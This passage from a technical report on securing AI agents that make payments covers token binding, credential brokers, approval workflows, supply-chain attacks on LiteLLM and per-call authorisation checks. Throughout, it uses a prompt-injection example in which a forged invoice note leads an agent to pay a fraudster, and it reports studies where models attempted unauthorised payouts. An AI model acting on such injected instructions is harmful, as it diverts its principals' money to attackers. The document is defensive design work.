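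The company must then remove the stolen key from the broker's trusted list at once. If the broker keeps a temporary copy of that list, it must refresh the copy too. All legitimate tokens signed with the key also stop working, but this is a brief inconvenience because each token lasts only five minutes.

Issuers also replace their keys routinely, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful if the theft goes undetected. The issuer publishes the new public key alongside the old one before it starts signing with the new private key. The broker uses `kid` to choose between the two public keys. Once the last token signed with the old key expires, the company removes that key from the list. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo advises companies to destroy old keys fully at this point, because forged tokens look legitimate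 and make an attack much harder to detect.

A company can also limit the damage from a stolen signing key in advance. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), the draft NIST guidelines, recommends restricting what each key is trusted for. If the broker accepts only payment tokens signed with a key reserved for them, a thief who steals the key for login statements cannot authorise a payment.

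### Tying the token to the agent's key

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to tie a token to a key pair held by the application that uses it. For the invoice agent, it works like this:

1. The agent's application creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
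2. It asks the login system for a token and attaches a proof, which is a small JWT signed with the private key. The proof's header contains the public key.
3. The login system verifies the proof and puts a hash of the public key into the new token, in the `cnf` claim.
4. When the application sends a payment request to the broker, it attaches the token and a new proof made for this request.
5. The broker verifies the proof's signature and checks that its public key matches the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this request and this token.

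The payload of the proof in step 4 could look like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "proof-91b6e0d4",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://broker.company.example/payments",
  "iat": 1796637605,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo"
}
```

Here `htm` and `htu` are the method and web address of the request, `iat` is the time the application made the proof, and `ath` is a hash of the token. The `jti` is the proof's ID, which is separate from the token's ID. A thief who has only the token cannot make a valid proof, and a proof made for one token doesn't work with another.

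Binding also helps when a service misuses the tokens it receives. The audience check should stop this too, but Fett and colleagues say that giving every service its own audience has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. Using both makes sense for a payment broker.

Binding a token to a key protects it only if the service checks the binding. Software that supports only bearer tokens will probably accept a bound token without proof that the sender holds the key, because the JWT standard requires recipients to ignore claims they don't recognise. The broker must therefore require this proof whenever the token contains a key hash.

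The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, which contains the supplier and the amount. HTTPS protects the body on its way to the broker. But if a badly configured server logged both the token and a fresh proof, someone with access to the log could send a different body to the same address until the proof became too old. The broker can prevent this by recording each proof's `jti`, but only once it has received the original request. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026), a draft without IETF endorsement, instead binds tokens using a standard for signing web requests, which can also cover a hash of the body.

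*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens without this kind of proof. Its system gives an agent a short-lived permission for a single tool call and ties it to the agent's key. In one experiment, the complete system blocked all 190 attack attempts. When the researchers removed the proof, 20 succeeded, all using a replayed token or a permission transferred from another client. All 30 legitimate requests succeeded in both versions.

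The researchers chose the mix of attacks, so the share of 20 in 190 doesn't estimate how often tokens get stolen. They also simulated the proof in this experiment rather than using DPoP. The result does show that the system's other checks didn't make up for the missing proof.

### A token copied after 20 seconds

Suppose the login system issues a token at 10:00:00 and a thief copies it from a log at 10:00:20. The table shows how long the thief could use it if the broker had no replay check and nobody revoked the token.

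| What the thief has | Lifetime of 60 seconds | Lifetime of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| An unbound token | 40 seconds | 59 minutes 40 seconds |
| A bound token without the private key | Not at all | Not at all |
| A bound token and the private key | 40 seconds | 59 minutes 40 seconds |

A short lifetime works well against a person who finds the token in a log the next morning, but less well against a program that watches the log and can send a request in less than a second. The token can also stay usable for longer than the table shows. The JWT standard lets recipients allow extra time, usually no more than a few minutes, because computers' clocks differ. If the broker allows one extra minute, the thief has 100 seconds instead of 40.

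A replay check makes a stolen unbound token useless once the agent has paid with it. If the thief uses it first, the broker accepts the thief's request and refuses the agent's.

The thief still couldn't choose where the money goes, because Alice's token covers only supplier 2047 and the broker takes the account number from the register. A stolen token for reading a mailbox would be more dangerous, because a program could download a lot of email in 40 seconds.

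### Keeping tokens and keys away from the model

The application can attach the credentials without showing the model the token or the private key. The model writes a call that names the payment tool, the supplier and the amount. The application then adds the token, signs a proof and sends the request to the broker.

If the token were in the model's context, an attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the model to include the token in an email or a web address. The token could also end up in the agent's saved notes, in the conversation logs or with the company that hosts the model. Encrypting the token would not help, since an attacker could use the encrypted copy just as well. Developers also have to remove credentials from error messages and tool results before the model reads them, because some programs print the whole failed request.

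An agent that can run commands or open files needs stricter separation from the private key. If the key is in a file that the agent's tools can read, the model can get it with an ordinary tool call. A separate process under a different account can hold the key and sign proofs on request, or a hardware module can sign without releasing the key. A thief then cannot copy the key, but any program allowed to request signatures can still use it.

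Fett and colleagues discuss a similar problem in web browsers. Malicious code running inside an application may be unable to copy the private key, but it can have the application sign proofs. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. The broker can prevent this later use by requiring each proof to include a nonce, a recent, unpredictable value that the broker has chosen. Fett and colleagues think there is most likely no feasible defence at this level against code that uses the key through the running application, except keeping such code out.

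Prompt injection can have the same effect without any malicious code. Suppose the company had issued a broader token allowing a payment of up to €4,200 to any account. The agent believes the note in the invoice and proposes to pay the fraudster. Its application attaches the genuine token and signs a fresh proof with the genuine key. The token has the right audience, nobody has used or revoked it, and the proof matches the request, so both pass every check. Ding and colleagues likewise exclude prompt injection from the attacks their system is meant to stop. To catch this payment, the broker has to compare the account in the request with the supplier register or with an approval signed by the finance director.

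## What the broker does with a request

So far, the broker has been a single program that verifies a token and then allows or refuses a payment. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) splits it into one component that makes decisions and another that handles secret keys. The design also covers human approval and what should happen when part of the broker fails.

Hartman, who works at the security training organisation SANS, submitted CB4A as an individual Internet-Draft on 29 March 2026. The IETF has not endorsed it. The draft expired on 30 September, and there seems to be no newer version. It contains no test results, so the case for it relies on its reasoning.

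### One payment, step by step

Suppose Alice's agent has read the invoice and believed the false note. Its application sends the broker a signed request, which Hartman calls a task request envelope. It could look like this, with the signature shortened:

```json
{
  "envelope_version": "1.0",
  "agent_svid": "spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent",
  "request_id": "5d0c7b1e-2f64-4c1a-9a57-8e3b6f20d914",
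  "timestamp": "2026-12-07T10:00:05Z",
  "target": {
    "service": "payments",
    "action": "initiate",
    "resource": "supplier-2047",
    "scope": ["payments:initiate"]
  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id": "alice-invoice-318",
    "description": "Finance director approved the new account"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60,
  "signature": "MEUCIQDk..."
}
```

The signature proves which agent made the request, but not that Alice wanted it. Hartman's format has no field for an amount and refers to her instruction only through `task_id`, which the agent's side fills in. In this example, the application therefore also sends Alice's token, which limits the payment to supplier 2047 and €4,200. The supplier register lookup in step 3 is another addition to Hartman's design.

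1. The application signs the envelope with the private key from the agent's SPIFFE identity and sends it to the broker with Alice's token.
2. The policy component verifies both. It compares the service, action and scope with the company's policy and with the agent's usual behaviour.
3. It looks up the supplier's account in the register and signs a decision that allows one payment of up to €4,200 to that account. It could also have refused, narrowed the request or passed it to a person.
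4. The credential component verifies the signature on the decision. It fetches the company's long-lived payment key from a vault, a protected store for secrets, and uses the key to obtain a token that covers only this payment and lasts 60 seconds. It then erases the long-lived key from its memory.
5. The agent's application sends the payment to the payment service with the new token and a proof of possession.
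6. The token expires. For another payment, the agent has to start again with a new request.

The money goes to the account in the register, regardless of what is in the `description`. If the agent had put the new account number in `resource`, the policy would have required the finance director's approval.

### Why the decisions and the keys are separate

Under Hartman's rules, the policy component must never touch a secret key, and the credential component must never make a policy decision. What an attacker gains depends on which component they take over.

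| What the attacker controls | What they gain | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Requests in the agent's name, and any token it currently holds | The power to approve a request |
| The policy component | The power to approve any request | The long-lived keys |
| The credential component | The long-lived keys, as it uses them | The power to sign approvals, which they no longer need |

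Compromising either the policy component or the credential component does not expose the other's keys, but Hartman overstates the separation by writing that it does not yield the other component. The credential component issues a token for anything the policy component has signed, so an attacker who controlled the policy component and one agent could approve that agent's requests and receive working tokens. An attacker in the credential component could take the payment key and use it without approval. Hartman rates this as the only critical threat in the design and accepts that the key has to be in memory briefly.

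The separation still seems worthwhile because the two components face different risks. The policy component is easier to reach because it processes requests that a manipulated agent may have written, but it holds no keys for an attacker to steal. If it built its rules by pasting text together, a supplier name containing code could change a rule. Hartman forbids this method and requires a policy language with fixed data types. The credential component reads only short, signed decisions, so an attacker has fewer ways to reach it.

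A break-in at the credential component also takes more work to clean up, because the company has to replace every long-lived key that passed through the component, at every bank and service. After a break-in at the policy component, the company replaces one signing key, and the tokens already issued expire within minutes.

Hartman seems too optimistic in expecting the same security properties when all the components run on one person's laptop, because anyone who takes full control of the laptop controls all of them. A company that wants the benefit of separating the components should run them on different machines with different administrators.

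### The agent's explanation does not count

CB4A's central rule is that the policy component must not evaluate the text in the `description` field when it decides on a request. It may use only the agent's verified identity, the match between the request and the policy, the agent's past behaviour, and the rules on which requests need a person's approval.

An attacker can influence the explanation through the invoice. If a persuasive explanation could change the decision, attackers would try different wordings until one worked. A policy component that used a language model to judge explanations would itself be vulnerable to prompt injection. The rule keeps the explanation out of the decision, so Hartman sees no remaining risk from manipulated explanations as long as developers follow it.

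The rule is easy to break by accident. In a worked example in Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, the policy component checks whether the requested scope is appropriate for the task. But the envelope describes the task only in the justification, which the component has to ignore. It can make this check only if it has a record of the task that the agent could not write, such as Alice's token.

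Comparing the request with the agent's past behaviour cannot fill this gap either. An invoice agent might normally pay €4,200 on a weekday morning, so the fraudster's payment would look normal too.

The explanation is useful after something has gone wrong. If the company discovers a fraud, the text can show that the agent relied on an approval in an invoice, and investigators can then look for other invoices with the same note. Hartman's log format stores only a hash of the envelope, though, so the company also has to keep the envelope itself, and can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. An attacker may have written part of the text, which is a particular concern if investigators have a language model search the logs.

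### Forwarding, issuing or lending

In the example, the agent receives a short-lived token and contacts the payment service itself. Hartman describes two other ways to give an agent access. The broker can add the real credential to the agent's call and forward it, or lend the agent the real key and revoke it after the task.

| | Forwarding the call | Issuing a short-lived token | Lending the real key |
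|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds for the service | Nothing | A token for seconds or minutes | The long-lived key until someone revokes it |
| Delay | On every call | Once per token | None on the calls themselves |
| Compatibility | Any service whose requests the broker understands | Services that can issue short-lived tokens | Any service |
| If the broker fails | Calls stop at once | Calls stop when the current tokens expire | The key keeps working, perhaps indefinitely |

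Hartman recommends issuing tokens wherever the service supports them, because the broker then doesn't have to handle all the traffic. Suppose the broker adds 20 milliseconds to each request it handles. An agent that reads 1,000 files would lose 20 seconds if the broker forwarded every call, but only 20 milliseconds if one token covered all of them.

Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, considers this recommendation backward for most companies and would forward calls by default. Posta argues that most online services, including GitHub with its personal access tokens, do not check for proof of possession, so the short-lived token is a bearer token in the memory of a program that an attacker may be able to manipulate. Posta works on a commercial gateway that forwards calls, so this is partly an argument for that product, but the point about compatibility is sound.

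Posta also goes too far in claiming that forwarding leaves nothing worth stealing on the agent's side. The agent needs a credential for the broker, and a thief could use it to send calls through the broker, although the policy would still apply to those calls. The company also runs both ends of the connection between the agent and the broker, so it can require proof of possession there even if the outside service doesn't support it.

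Forwarding is the better choice for Alice's payment. One extra step doesn't matter for a bank transfer, and the broker receives the actual payment rather than a request for permission to make one. With an issued token, the broker relies on the payment service to enforce the approved supplier, account and amount. If the service offers only a general "payments" token, the agent could get approval for one payment and then make another.

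Issuing tokens suits frequent, less risky calls to services with precise permissions, such as reading from a particular folder in cloud storage. Lending the real key makes sense only for an old system that supports neither alternative, and Hartman advises against it for anything new. A company with such a system might do better to keep the agent away from it.

### When a person has to approve

Hartman sorts requests into three tiers. The examples in the table are invented.

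| Approval | Kind of request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low risk, allowed in advance and normal for this agent | Paying a registered account within Alice's limit |
| By notification | Moderate risk or unusual for this agent | The first payment to a supplier that joined last week |
| With a security key | High risk, destructive or administrative | Paying an account outside the supplier register |

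Automatic decisions should take less than 10 milliseconds. In the middle tier, the broker sends a notification to the approver's device and refuses the request if nobody answers within a set time, five minutes by default. Five minutes may suit an engineer on call, but a finance director could easily be in a meeting, and most invoices can wait a day. In the highest tier, the approver must use a security key or similar device based on the FIDO2 standard. These devices work only with the genuine website, whereas a fraudster can trick someone into entering a texted code on a fake site.

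The request also has to reach the right person. Hartman would send it to the owner of the agent or of the service, and pass it to a manager or backup if nobody answers. For a new bank account, the policy should name the finance director and a deputy. Otherwise, an unanswered request could go to a manager who has no authority to approve the account.

In the middle tier, Hartman has the approver see the agent's identity, the action, its scope and the justification. This brings back the problem that the central rule was meant to remove, since the fraudster's text can now persuade the person who decides. If the finance director's screen says that the director has already approved the account, a busy director may assume they have forgotten. The facts on the screen should come from sources the agent cannot write to:

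| What the director sees | Source |
|---|---|
| Alice's name and the €4,200 | Alice's verified token |
| The account that would receive the money | The exact request the broker will carry out |
| The supplier's current account and phone number | The supplier register |
| The agent's explanation, if shown at all | The agent, with a warning that nobody has verified it |

With this information, the director can see that the account is different and call the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

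The July version of MCP lets a tool request confirmation during a call. As Model Context Protocol explains, the server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before a query deletes data. This helps protect against mistakes, but it can't replace the director's approval, because the question comes from the tool's server and the answer comes back through the agent's application, which could be faulty or compromised.

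An approval must also apply only to the request the director saw. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to pay one account and then pay another, or use the same approval twice. Hartman calls for signed approvals but doesn't specify what the signature must cover. The broker could compute a hash of the supplier, account, amount and request ID, and include it in the data the director's security key signs. Before the payment, it would compute the hash again from the actual call and refuse the payment if the two differed. It would also record the request ID to prevent a second use.

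People who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Suppose the agent makes 400 payments a month, 8 of them to new accounts. At two minutes each, checking them all would take the director more than 13 hours, and nearly every answer would be yes. A more precise policy, which required approval only for payments to new accounts, would cut this to 16 minutes and make the director more likely to catch a bad payment.

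Hartman suggests limiting how many approval requests an agent can make, forcing a pause after a run of approvals, flagging unusual patterns, and sometimes presenting a harmless request as suspicious to check whether the approver is paying attention. Hartman gives no evidence in the draft of how well these measures work, and concedes that technical controls cannot fully solve the problem. A forced pause at the end of the month would also delay legitimate payments, and a manipulated agent could deliberately use up its limit to block them.

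### When part of the broker fails

If the policy component, the credential component, the vault or the log is unavailable, CB4A refuses every new request. If only the approval service is down, automatic approvals continue and all others stop. If the SPIRE service that identifies agents fails, agents that already have an identity can keep using it until it expires, which by default is an hour after they received it.

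These rules make issuing tokens less of an advantage during an outage. Hartman's comparison treats only the forwarding broker as a single point of failure. But when tokens last 60 seconds, an outage of the component that issues them stops the agents about a minute later.

Refusing is reasonable for invoices, since a late payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one. But Hartman warns that staff under pressure may set up undocumented shortcuts around the broker. The draft therefore lets two people together bypass the policy component in an emergency for a limited time, 30 minutes by default, followed by a mandatory review. This procedure still writes to the log, so it doesn't help when the log is down. A company should decide in advance how staff will make urgent payments without the agent.

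A forwarding broker can also fail after the payment service has received the payment but before the agent gets a reply. If the agent tries again, the company may pay twice. Before retrying, the application should use the `request_id` to check the payment's status with the payment service, which requires the broker to pass the ID along with the payment.

### Going round the broker

A broker protects nothing if the agent can reach the payment service with another credential. This could be an old key in a configuration file, a password in the memory of another program on the same computer, or a token from an earlier request that has not yet expired. Hartman draws on the experience of companies that control their employees' access to cloud services, and recommends three kinds of protection:

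- The agent must have no access to the vault, whether through the network, its account permissions or the file system.
- The network should block direct connections from the agent to the services behind the broker, because a compromised agent won't send its calls to the broker voluntarily.
- The company should compare each service's own records with the broker's log. A payment that appears at the bank but not in the log went round the broker.

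The network block works well when the broker forwards payments, because the payment service can refuse every connection that doesn't come from the broker. It can't work the same way when the broker issues tokens, because the agent has to contact the service directly. This is another reason to forward payments. For issued tokens, Hartman's alternative is a small program that runs alongside the agent, intercepts outgoing calls and checks their tokens.

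Hartman also suggests canary credentials, which are fake keys that no legitimate program uses. If someone tries one, the company knows that an attacker has found where it was hidden, and the broker can revoke the agent's other tokens.

### The broker as a target

Moving keys from many agents into one broker means an attacker has to break into only one place. Hartman illustrates this danger with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use to send requests to many AI providers. It needs an access key for each provider.

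On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, a public site from which developers install Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attackers. The package normally gets more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

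Estimates of the damage use different measures. Hartman's figure is about 500,000 corporate identities, while Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August, in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

Hartman says the attack succeeded because many long-lived keys were kept together in the gateway. LiteLLM's account only partly supports this. The malware took secrets from any computer that installed the package, including developers' machines, and customers who ran the official ready-made image of the gateway were not affected.

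Concentrated keys helped the attackers get in. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to a compromised security scanner in LiteLLM's build system. All the steps in that system shared one environment, which contained the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. The scanner could therefore read those credentials, although it didn't need them.

A second attack fits Hartman's argument better. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October its release system built, signed and published a malicious version, despite the security improvements it had made after March. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker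 used the key to enter the tool and took an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, count three stolen GitHub tokens.

This time the malware also copied the AI providers' keys from the gateway's database, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), and the ready-made images labelled "latest" were infected too. Martin cites the security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A 60-second token copied that morning would have expired by then, but a long-lived key still worked.

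The October attack also shows why an approval should require more than a token. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. If approval had also required someone to touch a security key, the attackers could not have approved the release with the tokens alone.

A broker is also software that somebody has to install and update, so malware could reach it in the same way. The company should install an exact version that it has reviewed, identified by its hash, rather than the version labelled "latest". Checking the signature would not have helped in October, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious version.

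The company can also limit what a thief could get from the broker. Posta concedes that a forwarding gateway creates a database of every user's tokens, and describes encrypting each token so that the component storing it cannot decrypt it without authorisation from a separate service. The gateway still handles the decrypted token when it forwards a call, so the company should ask its bank to enforce a daily limit on payments made with the broker's key. That limit would hold even if an attacker took over the whole broker.

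Despite this risk, a broker seems safer than giving each agent its own long-lived keys, but only if the company runs the credential component on a machine that does nothing else. Agents read untrusted content all day and often run on computers with many other programs.

### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

Many agents will reach the broker or the services behind it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization* (2026), part of MCP's July specification, makes authorisation optional, so a company can follow the whole protocol and still let anyone call its tools. For servers that communicate over the web and do use authorisation, it specifies how a client gets a token and how the server checks it.

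| Matter | What the rules require | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Intended recipient | The client requests a token for a named server, and the server rejects tokens meant for others | An authorisation server that supports this |
| Lifetime | Nothing fixed, though they recommend short-lived tokens | A limit, such as five minutes |
| Theft | Secure storage of tokens | Proof of possession, since the rules use bearer tokens |
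| Permission | A token with enough scope for the operation | A policy for individual calls |
| Records | Nothing | A log of requests and decisions |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it received to another service. A broker that forwards calls over MCP must therefore get a separate token for the payment service. This fits Hartman's design, in which the agent's credential works only at the broker.

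The main security change in July concerns clients that use several authorisation servers. If a response names the server that issued it, the client must check that this is the server it meant to use. Without this check, a malicious authorisation server could get the client to send it a login code issued by a legitimate one. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of established practice rather than new ideas about authorisation.

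Two of the rules fit poorly with a broker. Under one, servers that run on the same computer as the client should take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program. Both LiteLLM attacks searched the environment for secrets, and an agent that can run commands may be able to read it too. The company could put only a credential for the broker there.

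Under the other rule, when an agent's token lacks a permission it needs, the client should request a new token with that permission and all the permissions it requested before. This saves repeated requests, but it can make an agent's token broader over a long session. If Alice's agent reads files in the morning and pays an invoice in the afternoon, it may end up with one token for both. Hartman's broker would issue a separate short-lived token for each. The company can also set the authorisation server to keep payments separate.

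*MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), from Tigera, which sells software for controlling agents, points out that the token identifies the application, not the agent inside it. Two hundred agents in one application would look the same to the server. To know which one made a payment, the company running the agents needs a SPIFFE identity or something similar for each.

The July version does make one part of the broker's work easier. Each web request must now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the rest of the message. At Alice's company, a gateway could deny the payment tool to an agent that only extracts figures. But the invoice agent is allowed to use that tool, and its call would have the same header whether the money was going to the supplier or the fraudster. The account number is in the body, so the broker has to read the body too.

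## Checking the details of each call

A misled invoice agent can present a genuine credential and still ask to pay the fraudster, so something has to check the account number in the call. Having another model check the call may not be enough. *PROVISO* (2026) describes a banking test in which a user asked for an extra payment to cover a Spotify price rise. The subject line of a past transaction contained a different account number and an instruction to update a scheduled payment. The agent proposed the update with the new account, and TS-Guard, which screens tool calls, allowed it. A more reliable method is per-call authorisation, in which ordinary software decides whether to allow each call based on its details, including the values of its arguments.

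### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes authorising each call from choosing which tools an agent has. Many systems only choose the tools and check the format of the arguments. A format check can reject an account number with a missing digit, but it would accept a thief's correctly formatted account number.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents and looked for a check on the argument values between the model's output and the action. None of the three had one by default:

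- LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, looks up the tool by name, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can add a step in which a person approves calls, but they have to set it up themselves.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments.
- Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which can move money, limits the agent to a fixed list of actions and to whatever its access key permits. Within those limits, it forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

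These are design decisions that leave authorisation to the developer, and Mellafe Zuvic does not report them as vulnerabilities. They matter because a developer may assume that the toolkit already handles authorisation. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain ran a call that replaced the shop's payout account with an attacker's.

Models do propose such calls. In a simulated payment service, an attacker disguised a request as a routine update from the finance department, and two cheaper models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, tried to make the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. A company that processes thousands of invoices has a good reason to pick a cheaper model, but in a separate comparison of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of attacks on average, compared with 19% for the flagship models.

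### ScopeGate's five checks

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own control, sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model. It checks a payment in this order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool. ScopeGate refuses any other tool, including one with a slightly misspelt name.
2. Authorisation: each restricted argument must have a value from its list of permitted values. The fraudster's account fails here.
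3. Money ceiling: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the application must supply a key that identifies this action, so that a repeated call does not pay twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed everything else, and treats any error during the checks as a refusal.

No value in the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. For example, if another agent at Alice's company updated the supplier register from incoming emails, a fraudster could get an account onto the permitted list weeks before sending an invoice, and the authorisation check would then approve the payment.

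Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared ways to get round the checks, such as lookalike letters, invisible characters and missing keys, and none worked. An attacking model then had 40 attempts and learned the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model produced, and allowed all ten legitimate test calls. These results are reassuring about the code, but they cover only the attacks that one researcher and one model came up with.

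The prepared attacks did expose an error in an earlier prototype, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Programs use this value for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above €5,000 doesn't refuse it. The corrected rule allows only finite amounts between zero and the ceiling, and NaN fails that test. Developers should generally write such checks as conditions for allowing a call, because an unforeseen value then leads to a refusal.

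ScopeGate would stop the payment to the fraudster, but it doesn't check payments against Alice's request. If the permitted list held the accounts of all registered suppliers, the agent could pay the right amount to the wrong supplier. If the ceiling were €5,000, an invoice altered from €4,200 to €4,900 would also pass. To catch these errors, the policy needs limits taken from Alice's request.

### Limits taken from the user's request

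The token described earlier limits the supplier and the amount because Alice confirmed both on a page from the login system. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, try to set such limits automatically. Their system turns the user's own message into an "intent certificate", a short-lived record of the actions, resources and amounts that the request covers. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's earlier output cannot add anything to it. The system then hides tools the request doesn't need and compares each call with the certificate.

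If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, for example, a call with 2350 fails. If a user wants a summary of a document that contains an order to export all records, the certificate covers only reading and summarising. A request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves needs two certificates, and the system issues the deletion certificate only after the user has chosen a record.

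A certificate can never permit more than the company's existing policy, but it may permit more than the request if the system misunderstands what was asked. When Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates for 55 requests, the models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact resources in only 18% to 58%.

In complete runs with the same models, 198 trials involved an attack or an ambiguous request. None led to a completed unsafe action, but 40 left an unsafe draft waiting for somebody's approval, and in 24 of these the agent had inflated an amount. The absence of completed unsafe actions is less impressive because none of the 108 legitimate trials finished without review either. Of those, 36 produced a draft and 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call. Zhu and Wang later applied stricter rules to the recorded runs, which removed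 all the unsafe drafts but also cut the useful ones from 36 to 15.

An accurate certificate for Alice's invoice would include the supplier and the amount of €4,200, so it would stop a payment of €42,000. It would not include an account number, because she didn't mention one, so nothing in it would contradict the fraudster's account number. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that defending against an attack on the details of an authorised action requires a separate check of where those details came from.

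*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the request, but lets the rules change as the agent learns more. A language model writes rules about tools and arguments before the agent starts, and proposes new ones after each tool result. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect automatically if they allow only calls that the old rules already allowed, and otherwise need approval.

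Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically. With a careful human reviewer, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

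Alice's invoice shows a weakness in the automatic part. Suppose the initial rules allow a payment of €4,200 to any account, because she didn't name one. After the agent reads the invoice, the model proposes allowing only the account printed there. The solver correctly finds that this permits fewer calls, so the change takes effect without approval, and the fraudster's account is now the only one the agent may pay.

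The careful reviewer in Shi and colleagues' test would have prevented this by refusing any initial rule that left the recipient of a payment open. A company can also block payments outside the supplier register with a fixed rule that the model's own rules cannot override. For the account number, this has the same effect as ScopeGate's ban on policy values from a model.

### AgentCap's token

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines limits on each call with a test of where the call's arguments came from. Its system, AgentCap, wraps the agent's MCP tools. For each call the model proposes, the wrapper requests a token from a policy engine, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

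The token is a signed JWT with thirteen fields:

- Its own ID, the agent, the session, the time of issue and the expiry time.
- The action, the resource, the purpose the agent declared and the number of calls allowed.
- The agent's trust score at the time of issue, the permissions it needed to hold already, and the groups of permissions it may not combine.
- A reference to the log entry that records the decision.

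In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but never more than it has.

The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold, and it checks them in this order:

1. The agent is not sandboxed, which means that the system has not cut it off after suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested tool corresponds to a permission in the policy's catalogue.
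3. The protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy accepts the declared purpose for this permission. For sending money, the sample policy accepts paying a bill or sending a payment.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough. The sample policy requires 0.8 out of 1 for payments.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite in the same session. Here it must have one for checking the account balance.
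7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in this session.

Only the third of these conditions would stop the fraud, by rejecting the account number. The model declares the purpose itself, and a misled invoice agent would declare that it was paying a bill. It could also check the balance first, as it would for any payment.

The trust score could also let a fraudster stop the company's other payments, even if the fraudulent invoice is refused. The score starts at 0.8 by default, and each refusal reduces it by 30%, so one blocked payment lowers it to 0.56. Each normal action then closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1. With the sample policy's threshold, the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anything again, and three refusals in a row would sandbox it. For an agent that reads strangers' documents all day, it seems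 better to investigate the source of a refused request than to penalise the agent so heavily.

### Where an argument came from

To use the third condition, the company marks each source as trusted or untrusted and lists the arguments to protect. The user's instruction and selected fields that the application controls count as trusted. Free text from documents, messages and tool results counts as untrusted. AgentCap records which values came from which source and refuses a protected argument if only untrusted sources support it.

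The fraudster's account number appears only on the invoice, so AgentCap refuses the payment. The supplier's old account number is also in the register, which the company has marked as trusted, so AgentCap allows payment to that account once the agent has looked it up. An honest invoice that prints the same number doesn't block the payment, because the agent also got the number from the register.

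The sample policy protects only the recipient, so if the fraudster changed the amount to €42,000, the provenance test would not check it. In Alice's case the company could protect the amount too, since her request contains the correct figure.

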